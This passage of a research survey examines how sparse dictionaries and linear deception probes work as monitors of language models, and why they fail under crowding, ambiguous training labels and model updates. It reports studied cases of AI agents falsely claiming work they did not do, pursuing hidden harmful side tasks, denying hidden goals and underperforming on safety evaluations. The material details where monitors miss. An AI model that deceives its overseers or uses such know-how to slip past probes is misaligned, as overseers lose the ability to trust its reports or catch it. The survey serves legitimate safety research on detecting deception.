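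A floor could have several causes. The penalty makes latents too weak even when their directions are right. Some concepts vary along curves, which a dictionary has to approximate with many straight directions. Activations may also have a dense part, present on nearly every input, which the penalty discourages the dictionary from representing. Gao and colleagues (2025) found that adding latents hardly reduced the error on random data with no structure, so an unstructured part of the activations could also produce a floor.

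All of these could occur in a layer with plenty of room, so the floor is not evidence that Gemma has run out of space for concepts. Interference limits how well one can read concepts from activations, whereas the residual measures a dictionary's error in reconstructing those activations.

Even if a dictionary explains 80% of the variance, the residual could still matter for monitoring, because a small share of the variance can have a large effect. Gurnee and colleagues (2026) isolated a component that typically made up only 6% to 7% of the variance of a concept's vector. When they swapped this component for that of another concept, the other concept appeared among the model's top five outputs in 59% of trials, compared with only 5% when they swapped everything except this component.

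### Dictionaries with random directions

Good test scores don't show that a dictionary has found the model's directions either. Korznikov and colleagues (2026) trained autoencoders while keeping some of their weights at random starting values, or while letting the directions move only slightly from them. Shi and colleagues give these scores:

| Test | Fully trained | Frozen or restricted |
| --- | --- | --- |
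| Predicting a latent's activity from a description in words | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Detecting a named concept with one latent | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Editing a chosen attribute through the latents | 0.72 | 0.73 |

Training does improve the directions, though. The gap widened when detectors could use five latents instead of one. In a different experiment that required precise control over which name GPT-2 small produced, a dictionary with frozen directions did much worse than trained ones. So the scores in the table are weak evidence about directions, but it would be wrong to conclude from them that dictionaries learn nothing.

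Korznikov and colleagues also built artificial activations from 3,200 known directions in 100 dimensions and trained dictionaries with 3,200 latents. Two common types of autoencoder explained about 67% of the variance, slightly more than the minimum for Claude 3 Sonnet, but only three of the 3,200 true directions had a close match in the dictionary. Another type recovered 99.9% of the directions under the same conditions.

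### Estimates from geometry

Instead of counting latents, we can estimate how many directions a layer has room for. This number depends very strongly on how much overlap we tolerate. Among a million random directions in 4,096 dimensions, a typical direction has an overlap of about 0.08 with its closest neighbour. Among ten trillion, this rises only to about 0.12, so tolerating about 50% more overlap makes room for ten million times as many directions. The number also depends strongly on the layer's width. Ten trillion random directions in 8,192 dimensions overlap less with their closest neighbours than 100,000 random directions do in the 768 dimensions of GPT-2 small.

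Guha (2026), in *Representational Capacity*, tried to measure the tolerated overlap in 45 open models. Guha computed the cosines between each model's token vectors and set the tolerance ε to their mean plus two standard deviations. The method assumes that cosines above ε mostly belong to related tokens, such as "cat" and "cats", while those below it show the extent of accidental overlap. Guha judged the method inapplicable to 14 models, mostly small ones, in which ε was above 0.2.

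For the remaining models, Guha converted ε into a number of directions, using a formula derived from sets of up to 32,000 vectors that an optimiser had pushed as far apart as it could. The results ranged from about 460,000 directions for Phi 2 to 8 × 10¹⁵ for Llama 2 70B. Llama 3.1 70B has the same width as Llama 2 70B, 8,192, but its ε is 0.044 instead of 0.100, which gives an estimate of 44 million. Guha considers the absolute numbers unreliable and recommends using them only to compare models. Even that seems doubtful here, since it is hard to believe that Llama 2 70B has room for nearly 200 million times as many concepts as Llama 3.1 70B.

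Even for a fixed tolerance, the answer depends on the method. For Llama 2 7B, with width 4,096 and ε = 0.0645, the possibilities include:

| Method | Number of directions |
| --- | --- |
| Guha's fit to random vectors | 277 |
| Adding directions one at a time | at least 27,000 |
| Guha's formula with four fitted constants | 40 million |
| Guha's formula with one fitted constant | 2.2 billion |
| Delsarte–Goethals code | at least 35 trillion |

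In the second row, each direction rules out about one in 27,000 of all possible directions, so at least about 27,000 can fit. Guha's two formulas fit the optimised vectors almost equally well but differ more than fiftyfold when extrapolated. The 40 million is not an upper bound, although Guha calls it one, because a Delsarte–Goethals code from the theory of error correction yields 2⁴⁵ directions in 4,096 dimensions with no overlap above 0.0625 (last row).

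More fundamentally, ε does not measure how full the space is. Random vectors in 4,096 dimensions have a mean overlap of 0 and a standard deviation of 1/64, so Guha's rule gives ε = 0.031 whether there are a thousand of them or a trillion. The rule also describes typical overlaps, whereas the formula treats ε as the maximum overlap. Guha acknowledges that token vectors may be a poor guide to the concepts in intermediate layers.

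### Effective features

Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, estimate how many directions a layer uses, not how many would fit. They add up each latent's activity over many inputs and divide by the total for all latents, which gives the latent's share pᵢ. The number of effective features is the exponential of the entropy of these shares:

F = exp(−the sum of pᵢ ln pᵢ)

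If four latents have equal shares of the activity, F is 4. If one has 70% and the others have 10% each, F is 2.6. In toy models with known directions, F correlated with the reference values (r = 0.94).

In one layer of the small language model Pythia-70M, about 21,000 latents were active at some point. Bereska and colleagues report an F of 5,600 for this layer in their text but 10,000 in a figure caption. The larger value is about 20 times the number of neurons, and either value would mean that the layer uses more directions than it has dimensions.

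F also depends on the training settings. On a small artificial task, it levelled off as the dictionary grew if the penalty was strong enough, but kept growing if the penalty was weak. Bereska and colleagues therefore recommend comparing only networks measured in the same way. Another drawback for monitoring is that F gives rare concepts very little weight. A latent with a millionth of the total activity hardly changes F, even if it detects deception.

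### Whether any model is near a limit

No measurement so far shows a real language model close to a capacity limit. The number of latents active at once is the closest thing to a warning sign, because interference depends much more on that number than on the total. Suppose the 12 million latents in use were all concepts with random directions, with 300 active at equal strength. By the random-direction estimate used earlier for a million concepts, a model would need about 25,000 dimensions for linear probes to read them all correctly, while the widest model in Guha's list has 16,384.

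This is weak evidence, however. Anthropic did not report the size of Claude 3 Sonnet, and 300 is an upper limit on an average that depends on the penalty λ. Many of the active latents are probably weak, or are fragments of the same concept. Even on these assumptions, the layer could have a direction for every concept, since the toy model's formula for the width this requires, k ln(n/k), gives only about 3,200.

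Better evidence would come from models that differ only in width. If the narrower models were near a limit, they should lack some of the wider models' concepts, starting with the rarest and least useful. Non-linear decoders should also fail to find the missing concepts; otherwise, the problem might lie with the probe. One could also teach a model many new concepts and check whether probes for the old ones get worse, even after the probes are retrained, and whether this happens less in a wider model.

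Bereska and colleagues observed a limit in small transformers that reverse short sequences. They gave the networks fewer and fewer dimensions, starting from 45. The networks used about 12 effective features at every width down to about 12, below which performance deteriorated and then collapsed. These networks did not use superposition, probably because their concepts were active on most inputs, so their limit was one feature per dimension. The limit should be much higher for language models with sparse concepts. Guha also calls for experiments that vary only the width, but notes that they would be expensive.

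## Deception probes: what limits a monitor in practice

In theory, interference between concepts can make a concept unreadable. Researchers have now tested enough deception probes to suggest how far such interference explains real monitors' mistakes.

### Building the probe

Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues published an influential design in 2025. As Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, describe it, training takes four steps:

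1. One prompt tells the model to pretend to be an honest person making statements about the world, and another tells it to pretend to be a deceptive one.
2. After each prompt, the researchers insert the same factual statement as the model's answer, for example one about the blue whale.
3. They record the activations at every token of the answer except the last five, so that the statement is still incomplete where the probe reads it.
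4. Logistic regression, a standard way to fit a linear readout to yes-or-no labels, finds the weights that best predict which of the two prompts came first.

To score a new response, one averages the readout over its tokens.

The answers are identical, so the label records only the instruction. The hope is that the activations differ mainly in an intention to deceive. The probe worked well in the original tests, which included models that concealed insider trading or deliberately did badly on a safety evaluation. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) gives the AUROC as 0.96 to 0.999, but the probe also flagged some completely honest responses.

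### High AUROC, many misses

AUROC summarises performance over all cut-offs, but a monitor uses only one. That cut-off has to be strict if most responses are honest, since even a 1% false-alarm rate means 10,000 false alarms per million honest responses.

In *AgentDecept*, Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents everyday tasks, such as returning a purchase or cleaning up a mailbox, and added pressure, for example through a message that appeared to come from someone in authority. Another model then compared each agent's report with the record of its actions. One agent ran out of permitted queries and deleted nothing, but reported that it had deleted all the emails in question. Zhang and colleagues fed the transcripts to an open model, GLM-4.7-Flash, and trained linear probes on the activations of one of its layers.

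On transcripts from Gemini agents, the probe for false claims had an AUROC of 0.979. A combined detector, which also looked for concealment and evasive wording, had 0.943. They caught the following shares of deceptive transcripts:

| False alarms allowed | False claims | All three kinds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 18.9% | 17.9% |
| 2% | 56.8% | 35.9% |
| 5% | 100% | 74.4% |

Only 37 transcripts contained false claims, and the probe caught seven of them at the strictest cut-off, so the true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from 10% to 34%. The false-alarm rate is per turn, whereas the catch rate is per transcript, and transcripts in the benchmark averaged 16 turns. GLM was processing text that Gemini had written, so the experiment doesn't show what a probe on Gemini's own activations would find.

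If honest and deceptive scores followed two normal curves of equal width, a probe with an AUROC of 0.979 would catch about 71% of deceptive cases at a 1% false alarm rate. The measured rate is much lower, which suggests that a few honest turns score higher than most of the false claims.

### Whether crowding explains the misses

None of these experiments was designed to test whether a layer holds too many active concepts, but a rough calculation gives an idea of how much this could matter. In the earlier example, 100 other concepts are active in random directions at width 4,096, each as strong as deception, and their interference has a standard deviation of about 0.16 of the signal.

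A cut-off of 0.36 keeps false alarms at 1%. The probe misses a deceptive input only if interference lowers the reading from 1 to below 0.36, a drop of more than four standard deviations. This happens about once in 40,000 cases, whereas the AgentDecept probe missed 30 of 37 at its strictest cut-off.

More active concepts would cause more misses, but no single number of concepts fits all the results. The AUROC of 0.979 would require about 500 active concepts, the catch rate at 2% false alarms about 800, and the catch rate at 1% false alarms about 2,000. In a narrower layer, all three numbers would shrink in proportion and still differ. Random crowding produces roughly normal noise, so the few honest turns with very high scores probably have something specific in common.

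Better evidence comes from training probes directly on the kind of deception they will face. If interference drowned out the signal, even these probes would fail. Natarajan and colleagues did this with Gemma 2 9B on ten deception datasets, using 80% of each for training and the rest for testing. The AUROC was at least 0.993 on nine of the ten. Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, made a similar comparison with Llama-3.1-8B:

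| Test data | Probe trained on role-play scenarios | Probe trained on the same kind of data |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reports about insider trading | 0.706 | 0.936 |
| Denials or admissions of insider trading | 0.874 | 0.950 |
| Deliberate underperformance | 0.606 | 0.869 |

The held-out tests rule out a probe that has just memorised labels. But a probe can succeed on new examples by using a quirk of the dataset, so a score near 1 doesn't prove that the layer represents a general concept of deception.

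A second experiment by Yoo and Skapars partly answers this objection. They took the 100 directions along which the role-play activations varied most (the top principal components) and used labels from the test domain to select the best 8 to 15, but fitted the probe's weights on role-play data alone. This raised the AUROC from 0.706 to 0.929 for the insider-trading reports and from 0.606 to 0.832 for deliberate underperformance, close to what probes trained on those domains achieved. Role-play and the other kinds of deception therefore share usable directions, but ordinary training had mixed these with directions that worked only for role-play.

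### Several concepts under one label

A probe can learn the wrong direction partly because "deception" covers several concepts. Natarajan and colleagues trained 2,000 probes on Gemma 2 9B, varying the pair of honest and deceptive prompts, the factual statements, the tokens and the layer. The choice of prompts accounted for 70.6% of the variance in performance, and the choice of layer for 2.7%.

Natarajan and colleagues then wrote prompts for 16 kinds of deception, such as bluffing, concealment and white lies. A probe trained with the original prompts had an average AUROC of 0.689 over the ten datasets. The best single probe averaged 0.721, and the best probe for each dataset averaged 0.797. The last figure is too optimistic because they picked each dataset's best probe after seeing the results. But when they chose the best probe on half of a dataset, it also came first on the other half in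 45% of cases, compared with 6% by chance. On artificial data where they knew the kind of deception in advance, the matching probe beat the original one for 12 of the 16 kinds.

The 16 kinds of deception are probably not 16 separate concepts. Probes for evasion, exaggeration, false alarms, forgery, tricks and white lies gave highly correlated scores, and the whole set fell into four groups.

Deception also looks different in a model's activations depending on whether the model was told to deceive. In *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception*, Luikham (2026) compared Llama-3.1-70B's responses when it had instructions to deceive and when it had only an incentive. For each setting, Luikham subtracted the average activations of honest responses from those of deceptive ones. The two resulting directions had a cosine of 0.519 for fabrication and 0.435 for omission, compared with 0.011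 for random directions. The directions clearly overlap, but a large part of each is different.

Interference does more harm when a probe is badly aimed. If a probe's direction has a cosine of 0.5 with the direction it should read, it picks up only half the signal. With 100 other concepts active, as in the illustration, it would miss about 19% of deceptive inputs at 1% false alarms, while a perfectly aimed probe would miss one in 40,000. Interference also does more harm when the signal is weak. If deception were active at 0.23 times the strength of the other concepts, even a perfectly aimed probe would catch only about 19% of deceptive inputs.

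In Luikham's experiments, probes trained on instructed deception were moderately worse at separating honest responses from spontaneously deceptive ones than probes trained on spontaneous cases (AUROC 0.918 versus 0.981). When the probes also had to identify the kind of deception, those trained on instructed cases recognised only 16% of the spontaneous fabrications and 39% of the omissions. Probes trained on spontaneous deception detected instructed deception almost perfectly, but spontaneous examples are much harder to collect.

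Correlated directions can also cause false alarms. Natarajan and colleagues noticed that the original probe flagged many harmless responses that involved writing fiction. Suppose the direction for fiction has an overlap of 0.4 with the probe. Under the assumptions of the illustration, the average reading on fictional text is then 0.4, above the cut-off of 0.36, so the probe flags more than half of it. Raising the cut-off would reduce these false alarms, but the probe would then miss more deception. A few such harmless topics could produce the pattern in AgentDecept, where a small share of honest turns score very high.

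### Truth or the expected answer

Training data can also fail to determine what a probe measures. Jayabahu studied this in a simple game. The prompt gives a language model a secret bit, 0 or 1, and then someone who claims to be an ally or a rival asks for it. The model should tell an ally the truth and give a rival the opposite value.

When the speaker is an ally, the true bit always matches the answer the game prescribes. A truth probe trained only on these trials has the same labels as a probe for the prescribed answer, so a researcher can't tell from the data which of the two it has learned. Jayabahu calls this perfect aliasing. With rivals, the true bit and the prescribed answer are always opposite, so a probe with an AUROC of 0.1 for the truth on those trials must have an AUROC of 0.9 for the prescribed answer.

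Jayabahu trained Gemma-2-9B with reinforcement learning until it lied to rivals every time. A probe fitted only on ally trials then had an AUROC of 0.006 on rival trials at the final layer, averaged over three training runs. The same activations still encoded the true bit, since a linear probe fitted on both kinds of trial recovered it with an AUROC of 1.000.

Such a low score is also evidence against crowding. Random interference adds noise to a probe's ranking, which moves the AUROC towards 0.5. A probe that ranks almost every pair in the wrong order must be responding to something systematic, in this case probably the prescribed answer. Jayabahu cites another experiment in which the average AUROC of deception probes fell to 0.376 after reinforcement learning, but doesn't claim that the cause was the same.

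A validation set of honest examples can't reveal the problem. Jayabahu gave Llama-3.1-8B several versions of the instructions to deceive rivals, without further training. For one version, a newly fitted probe and an older probe fitted under different instructions both classified every held-out ally trial correctly. On rival trials, the new probe had an AUROC of 0.080 and the old one 0.986. Refitting can therefore make a probe worse even when it scores perfectly on every available check.

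The game is far simpler than real deception. The probe fitted on both kinds of trial also had about twice as many training examples as the one fitted on ally trials. The prompt states the bit, so the successful probe may be reading a copy of it. In a version where the model had to work out the bit by comparing two quantities, the probe performed at chance through layer 16 and reached 1.000 in later layers, which is evidence against simple copying. But none of the models tested on that version deceived rivals reliably. The most important limit is that the remedy requires labeled examples of the model deceiving someone, which an overseer may not have if nobody has caught the model yet.

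von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, found similar problems in probes from earlier work. They had Llama 3.3 70B answer factual questions both as a helpful assistant and as characters such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. In the first test, each answer followed the prompt that had produced it, so a probe could succeed just by recognising the prompt. In the second, the true and false answers both followed the character's prompt.

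A third test set truth against obedience. The model had to add 7 and 6 and give the result in square brackets. The correct answer, "(13)", broke the formatting rule, while the wrong answer, "[11]", obeyed it. The AUROCs for four of the probes were:

| Training data | Separate prompts | Same prompt | Truth against obedience |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Honest and dishonest instructions (Goldowsky-Dill) | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
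| Role-play with an incentive to lie (Goldowsky-Dill) | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.393 |
| DolusChat, 129,776 responses | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.032 |
| Simple facts, some with orders to answer wrongly | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

DolusChat was the largest of the training sets, but the probe trained on it did worst on the third test. More examples don't help if obedience and truth go together in nearly all of them.

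The last row shows von Klinski and colleagues' own probe. Its training data included prompts that ordered the model to give wrong answers, followed by both right and wrong answers. The researchers labeled each answer by whether it was true. These examples were designed to separate truth from obedience, so the perfect score on the third test is unsurprising. The good result on the characters is more convincing, because the training data contained none of them.

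Other confusions probably remain. One of the earlier probes, tested on Gemma 4 31B, was nearly perfect on the obedience test and two similar ones, but its AUROC was only 0.171 when both answers followed the same character prompt. Whether a model playing a flat-earther is lying also depends partly on how lying is defined. Von Klinski and colleagues count as a lie any statement that contradicts what the model says as a normal assistant, because users see the same false claim either way.

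Natarajan and colleagues give a more realistic example, in which a model played a Boeing spokesperson told to protect the company's reputation, even by omitting information. When asked whether Boeing had known about software problems before the 737 MAX crashes, the model answered truthfully, but the original probe flagged the answer as deceptive. They suggest that the probe may classify the truth as deceptive when the model's role calls for a lie.

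### More flexible probes and broader data

If crowding were the main problem, non-linear probes should often do better than linear ones, because they can account for which other concepts are active. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (Moustafa, Feser and Mai, 2026) compared logistic regression with several alternatives, including a probe that also used products of pairs of activations. The probes were trained on one set of lies and tested on four others. On Mistral Small 3.1 24B, logistic regression had an average AUROC of 0.47, compared with 0.42 for the probe with products. On Gemma-2-27B, the probe with products scored about 0.05 higher than logistic regression. These results are only weak evidence that crowding isn't the main problem, since adding products is much cruder than the sparse optimisation recommended on theoretical grounds.

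The training data made a much larger difference. In one of the four test sets, the model falsely denied knowing how to carry out a hazardous task. Logistic regression had an AUROC of 0.13 or 0.14 on this set, depending on the layer, while a probe trained on half of the set reached about 0.95 on the other half. Moustafa and colleagues conclude that the first probe had learned a direction that runs the opposite way for these denials. This may be because safety training makes such a denial the expected answer, but they do not test this explanation.

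The strongest results so far come from much broader training data. Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, assembled 163,016 transcripts from 28 sources. Many end with a question such as "Did you answer accurately?". Both the earlier answer and the reply to this question can be honest or deceptive, and the data contain all four combinations. A probe therefore can't succeed just by recognising a deceptive first answer or the word "Yes".

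Hollinsworth and colleagues tested their probes on agents that had secret instructions to pursue a harmful side task while doing ordinary work. After each step, they added a question about whether the agent had done anything the user hadn't asked for, and compared the probe's scores for the replies "Yes" and "No". On SHADE-Arena, the probes' best AUROC was 0.987, compared with 0.977 for the best monitor that read only the text of the agent's actions. The advantage was larger at a 1% false alarm rate. After the agent Qwen3.5-397B began its side task, the best probe flagged 25 to 28 percentage points more of its steps than a text monitor based on the large model Kimi K3 did.

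The probes were still improving at 153,000 training examples. The agents and their layers stayed the same, so some of the mistakes made with fewer examples must have come from a lack of training data rather than a lack of room in the layer. Probes also did better on larger models. Crowding could explain this, because larger models usually have wider layers, but they also differ from small models in many other ways.

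More flexible probes helped in some cases. On most of the larger models, the four probe designs had AUROCs within 0.05 of each other. But on Kimi K3, two designs that combined information from many tokens and layers reached 0.98, compared with 0.89 for a set of linear probes that each read a single token.

On a second test with longer tasks, the probes raised too many false alarms until Hollinsworth and colleagues asked more specifically about a hidden side task. To do this, an overseer would need to know what to look for. They also set the cut-offs on the same data they used to measure performance, so the false-alarm rate on new data could differ from 1%.

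The probes could also detect lies that the text alone doesn't reveal. Hollinsworth and colleagues tested eight models trained to pursue a hidden goal and deny it. The probes separated false denials from true ones with an AUROC above 0.90 for five of the eight. But a simpler method did equally well, which was to ask the model whether it had answered truthfully and compare the probabilities it assigned to admitting and to denying a lie.

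One of these models promoted a fictional cloud provider, but only when the prompt said that the user was a business customer. In that setting, the probe caught 94% of the false denials with a 2% false alarm rate. When the prompt said that the user was on the free plan, the probe caught only 2% of the same denials. The goal was still stored in the weights, but apparently these prompts didn't activate it. A model might also learn to evade its probe, which would be a separate problem.

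### Dictionary latents as detectors

The latents of a sparse autoencoder have mostly been worse detectors than supervised probes, although they are learned without labels and so might seem to avoid the problem of ambiguous labels.

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared supervised detectors with dictionary latents on Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, using 500 concepts for each of two layers per model. The concepts came from published descriptions of the latents, so every concept had a latent that was supposed to match it. The supervised methods had 144 training examples per concept. The test also included texts in which a related word appeared with a different meaning. Subtracting the average activations of negative examples from those of positive ones gave one of the best detectors, and the latents were not competitive. Some of the descriptions may have been wrong, which could explain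 part of the gap.

A supervised probe can also combine several latents. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* on 113 classification tasks with Gemma-2-9B. For each task, they selected the 16 or 128 latents whose average activity differed most between the two classes and trained a logistic regression on them. They then added these probes to a set of other methods and used validation data to choose the best method for each task. They chose the latent probes for 14 of the 113 tasks, and average performance on the test data was slightly lower than without them.

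Latents did not improve the average result when Kantamneni and colleagues reduced the training data to as few as two examples, made positives as rare as 5%, or gave random labels to up to half of the training examples. They had expected latents to help more under difficult conditions like these, several of which are typical of monitoring. When the test data differed from the training data, for example in language, probes on latents often did worse than probes on raw activations. For deception, Moustafa and colleagues found that latents and raw activations performed about equally well.

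One advantage of latents is that their descriptions can reveal what a probe relies on. In one of Kantamneni and colleagues' tasks, the probe had to detect the phrase "living room". One of its eight latents responded to mentions of living rooms, but another responded to objects and materials from scientific experiments. Using only the most relevant latent raised the AUROC on text in other languages by 0.024. Yoo and Skapars used a similar method without a dictionary. They had a language model describe the 100 principal components of the role-play activations and rate how likely each was to generalise. A probe that used the 19 best-rated components had an AUROC of 0.881 on the insider-trading reports, up from 0.706, and needed no labels from that domain. On deliberate underperformance, the AUROC rose only from 0.606 to 0.662.

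## Sudden changes in training: when a monitor could stop working

The deception probes described above mostly read a fixed model, but developers often keep training a model after someone has fitted a monitor to it. In overloaded Hopfield networks and toy autoencoders, more data or training can abruptly change which directions the network uses. If language models behave similarly, a probe that works on one checkpoint (a saved copy of the model) could fail on the next.

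### Abrupt changes in language models

In the best-known case, models' internals and behaviour clearly changed together. In 2022, Catherine Olsson and colleagues at Anthropic studied induction heads, parts of the attention mechanism that continue repeated patterns. If "Ada Lovelace" appeared earlier in a text and "Ada" appears again, they make "Lovelace" more likely. The order parameter was how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. In models with at least two layers, it rose steeply during a short period early in training, just as induction heads formed. A change to the architecture that made induction heads easier to form also made this rise happen earlier.

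In *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models*, Hong and Hong (2025) looked for a similar change in a transformer with only 3.6 million parameters. They trained it five times to write like Shakespeare, one character at a time. Around steps 230 to 250 of 600, the average length of its correct words rose from about 1.5 to 2.5 characters. The variety of incorrect words peaked and then fell sharply, while the loss changed smoothly.

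Hong and Hong's main order parameter was dispersion. They divided the generated text into 21-word windows, counted the correct words in each, and divided the variance of this count by its mean. This ratio started near 1 and ended well below it, while the same ratio for incorrect words started low and ended near 1. Hong and Hong interpret this as an abrupt reorganisation inside the model, but gradual improvement would produce the same pattern. Suppose each word is correct with probability q, independently of the others. The count then has mean 21q and variance 21q(1 − q), so the dispersion is 1 − q for correct words and q for incorrect ones. As q rises, however slowly, the first falls and the second rises. This doesn't explain the sharp cusps that Hong and Hong found at steps 230 to 250, but they measured only the model's output, so it is unclear whether its activations changed too.

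In *Phase Transitions in the Output Distribution of Large Language Models*, Arnold, Schäfer and colleagues (2024) looked for rapid changes during training without choosing an order parameter in advance. For each point in training, they calculated how well an ideal classifier could tell whether a text came from the checkpoints just before that point or just after it. The score ranges from 0 (indistinguishable) to 1 (perfectly distinguishable), so a peak indicates a rapid change. They applied this method to Pythia, a family of open models with many published checkpoints, and compared the distributions of the models' weights in the same way.

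The weights of individual attention layers changed fastest at around 20,000, 40,000, 50,000 and 80,000 steps. When the comparison used six checkpoints on each side of a given step, the change in outputs peaked at the start of training and again near 80,000 steps, which only partly matched the weights. With one checkpoint on each side, short prompts also gave peaks near 20,000 and 40,000 steps. But the peaks in this second comparison came from single checkpoints where the outputs changed severely and then returned almost to normal, so Arnold and colleagues don't count them as transitions. Such a checkpoint could still matter for monitoring if a developer deployed it.

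Fine-tuning can also change behaviour quickly. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues found that training a model to write insecure code can make it give harmful answers to unrelated questions, an effect called emergent misalignment. Turner and colleagues reported that the change was sharp, even when they trained only a minimal adapter. Rao, Gong and colleagues tried to reproduce this in *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) by training Qwen2.5-14B on risky financial advice.

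Their internal order parameter measured how sharply the adapter's weights changed direction between consecutive groups of five steps. It spiked near step 200, but the spike didn't correspond to the rate of misaligned answers and didn't recur in later rounds of training. As written, the paper compares a spike in a minimal adapter with misalignment rates for a larger one, which weakens this result. Forty examples of safe advice also initially seemed enough to undo the misalignment, but the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones, and the rapid recovery largely disappeared once the lengths matched. Rao and colleagues did reproduce the misalignment itself, so they question only how sudden and stable the change is.

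None of these groups fitted a probe or a dictionary before the change and tested it afterwards.

### Jumps that come from the measurement

Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo argued in 2023 that many apparent jumps in ability come from the metric. Suppose a 20-token answer counts as correct only if every token is right. If accuracy per token goes from 80% to 90% to 98%, the share of correct answers rises from 1% to 12% to 67%. Rao and colleagues used a similar cut-off for misalignment, counting an answer as misaligned only if another model scored its alignment below 30 out of 100. If scores have a standard deviation of 10 and their mean falls steadily from 60 to 20, the misaligned share is 0.1% at the start, 16% halfway and 84% at the end.

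The time axis can have the same effect. If an ability grows in proportion to training steps and a graph shows 100 to 1,000,000 steps on a logarithmic scale, 90% of the growth appears in the last quarter of the graph. Small samples add noise that can look like a jump. Rao and colleagues judged 400 answers per checkpoint, so if the true rate were 20%, the measured rate would vary by about two percentage points by chance, or more if answers to the same question tend to agree.

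Hong and Hong reply that they used a linear time axis and several continuous measures, all of which changed at once. But the measures overlap, which weakens this reply. For instance, the correct and incorrect words in a window always add up to 21, so their counts have the same variance. Induction heads are a better reply because researchers could see the mechanism form and could change when it formed by changing the architecture. According to Hong and Hong, Schaeffer and colleagues accepted that some jumps could be real and recommended looking inside the model.

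The objection matters less for a monitor, because the monitor itself applies a cut-off. Even a smooth internal change can make it fail quite suddenly. In the earlier illustration, 100 other concepts are active at width 4,096 and the cut-off allows 1% false alarms. Suppose further training slowly rotates the direction for deception away from a frozen probe:

| Rotation | Deceptive inputs caught | AUROC |
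| --- | --- | --- |
| 0° | over 99.9% | 1.000 |
| 45° | 98.6% | 0.999 |
| 60° | 81% | 0.988 |
| 75° | 25% | 0.88 |

The monitor works almost as well at 45 degrees as at zero, but is nearly useless by 75. At 60 degrees, it misses a fifth of the deceptive inputs, even though its AUROC still looks excellent.

### What a finite model can show

No finite network has a phase transition in the strict sense, because only an infinite system has a true jump. In a system of N parts, the order parameter m fluctuates instead of staying at the lowest point of S(m), and the probability of each value is proportional to exp(−N·S(m)). In the background section's example of a first-order transition, the two valleys of S(m) are equally deep at r = 1. Near that point, their depths differ by (1 − r)/2, so the odds of finding the system in the outer valley are roughly exp(N(1 − r)/2). The probability therefore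 rises from 10% to 90% as r falls by about 8.8/N, which is 0.09 for 100 parts and 0.0009 for 10,000.

The usual test for a phase transition is whether the change gets sharper in larger models, and Hong and Hong leave that to future work. The formula also assumes equilibrium, but training isn't in equilibrium. They cite a review by Yasaman Bahri and colleagues that, for this reason, treats "phase transition" as a metaphor in deep learning.

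Grokking comes closer to the strict definition. In grokking, a small network first memorises its training examples and only much later, often abruptly, learns the general rule. Hong and Hong describe a theory by Noa Rubin, Inbar Seroussi and Zohar Ringel for two-layer networks, in which memorising and generalising correspond to two valleys that swap which one is stable, as in a first-order transition.

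Other changes are probably only crossovers. Arnold and colleagues found that Pythia's output goes from sensible to random around a certain sampling temperature. A program that picks each word by its overall frequency, with no interaction between words, showed a similar change.

A finite network can still change quickly in a single training run, even if the average over many runs looks smooth. Each run may spend little time between two valleys, but different runs may switch at different moments, which smooths the average. A monitor reads only one model, so a fast change in that model is enough to make the monitor fail.

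### Old probes on updated models

The closest evidence comes from tests of frozen probes on updated models. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, trained linear probes for harmful requests, private information, high-stakes situations and refusals on two models, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B. Duan then tested the same probes after 12 kinds of update, for a total of 2,520 comparisons:

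| Update | AUROC fell by at least 0.05 | AUROC below 0.70 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rounding the weights | 2% | 0% |
| Fine-tuning with an adapter | 43% | 14% |
| Fine-tuning an adapter on rounded weights | 54% | 14% |

Probes for private information were the most fragile, with a large drop in 57% of comparisons, compared with 8% for refusal probes. New probes trained on the updated activations typically recovered 98% of the loss, so the information was usually still there, but the old probes no longer read it well.

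Duan could also repair old probes without labels, by running the same prompts through both models, fitting a map from the new activations back to the old ones, and then applying the old probe. This succeeded in all 111 cases that needed repair, but the standard was lenient, as any score above 0.70 counted. The recovered scores are better evidence. For private information, the best AUROCs after repair were between 0.853 and 0.861, compared with 0.855 before the updates.

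An update to the model can also make a monitor's cut-off wrong without lowering its AUROC. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, set the cut-offs of probes for harmful prompts to allow 1% false alarms, then replaced the model with an updated version. The false-alarm rate at least doubled in 10 of 18 comparisons and at least halved in one. In the worst case it rose from 1.01% to 15.12%, although the AUROC never changed by more than 0.0058. If the spread of the scores stayed the same, a shift of 1.3 standard deviations could cause this rise. Resetting the cut-off on stored harmless prompts brought the rate back to its target in all nine comparisons in the first half of the study.

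Shire and Kim also describe an unpublished study that follows frozen probes through the supervised, preference and reinforcement learning stages after pretraining. Most of the gap between old and refitted probes appeared after the supervised stage. This narrows down when the damage happens, but measurements a whole stage apart can't show whether it happens suddenly.

There is even less evidence about dictionaries. *How Pruning Reshapes Features* (2026) reports how well published sparse autoencoders work after pruning, which removes some of a model's weights. In Gemma 3 1B, the share of variance that the dictionary failed to explain rose from 1.1% to 2.4% when one method removed half of the weights, and to 7.7% when a cruder method removed half. In Gemma 2 2B, the cruder method raised it from 27% to 53%. Pruning isn't training, so these results don't show how well a dictionary would work if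 the model learned new directions.

All of these studies compare models before and after an update. None follows an old probe or dictionary through a known abrupt transition, so whether such a transition would break a monitor remains untested.

### What physicists propose

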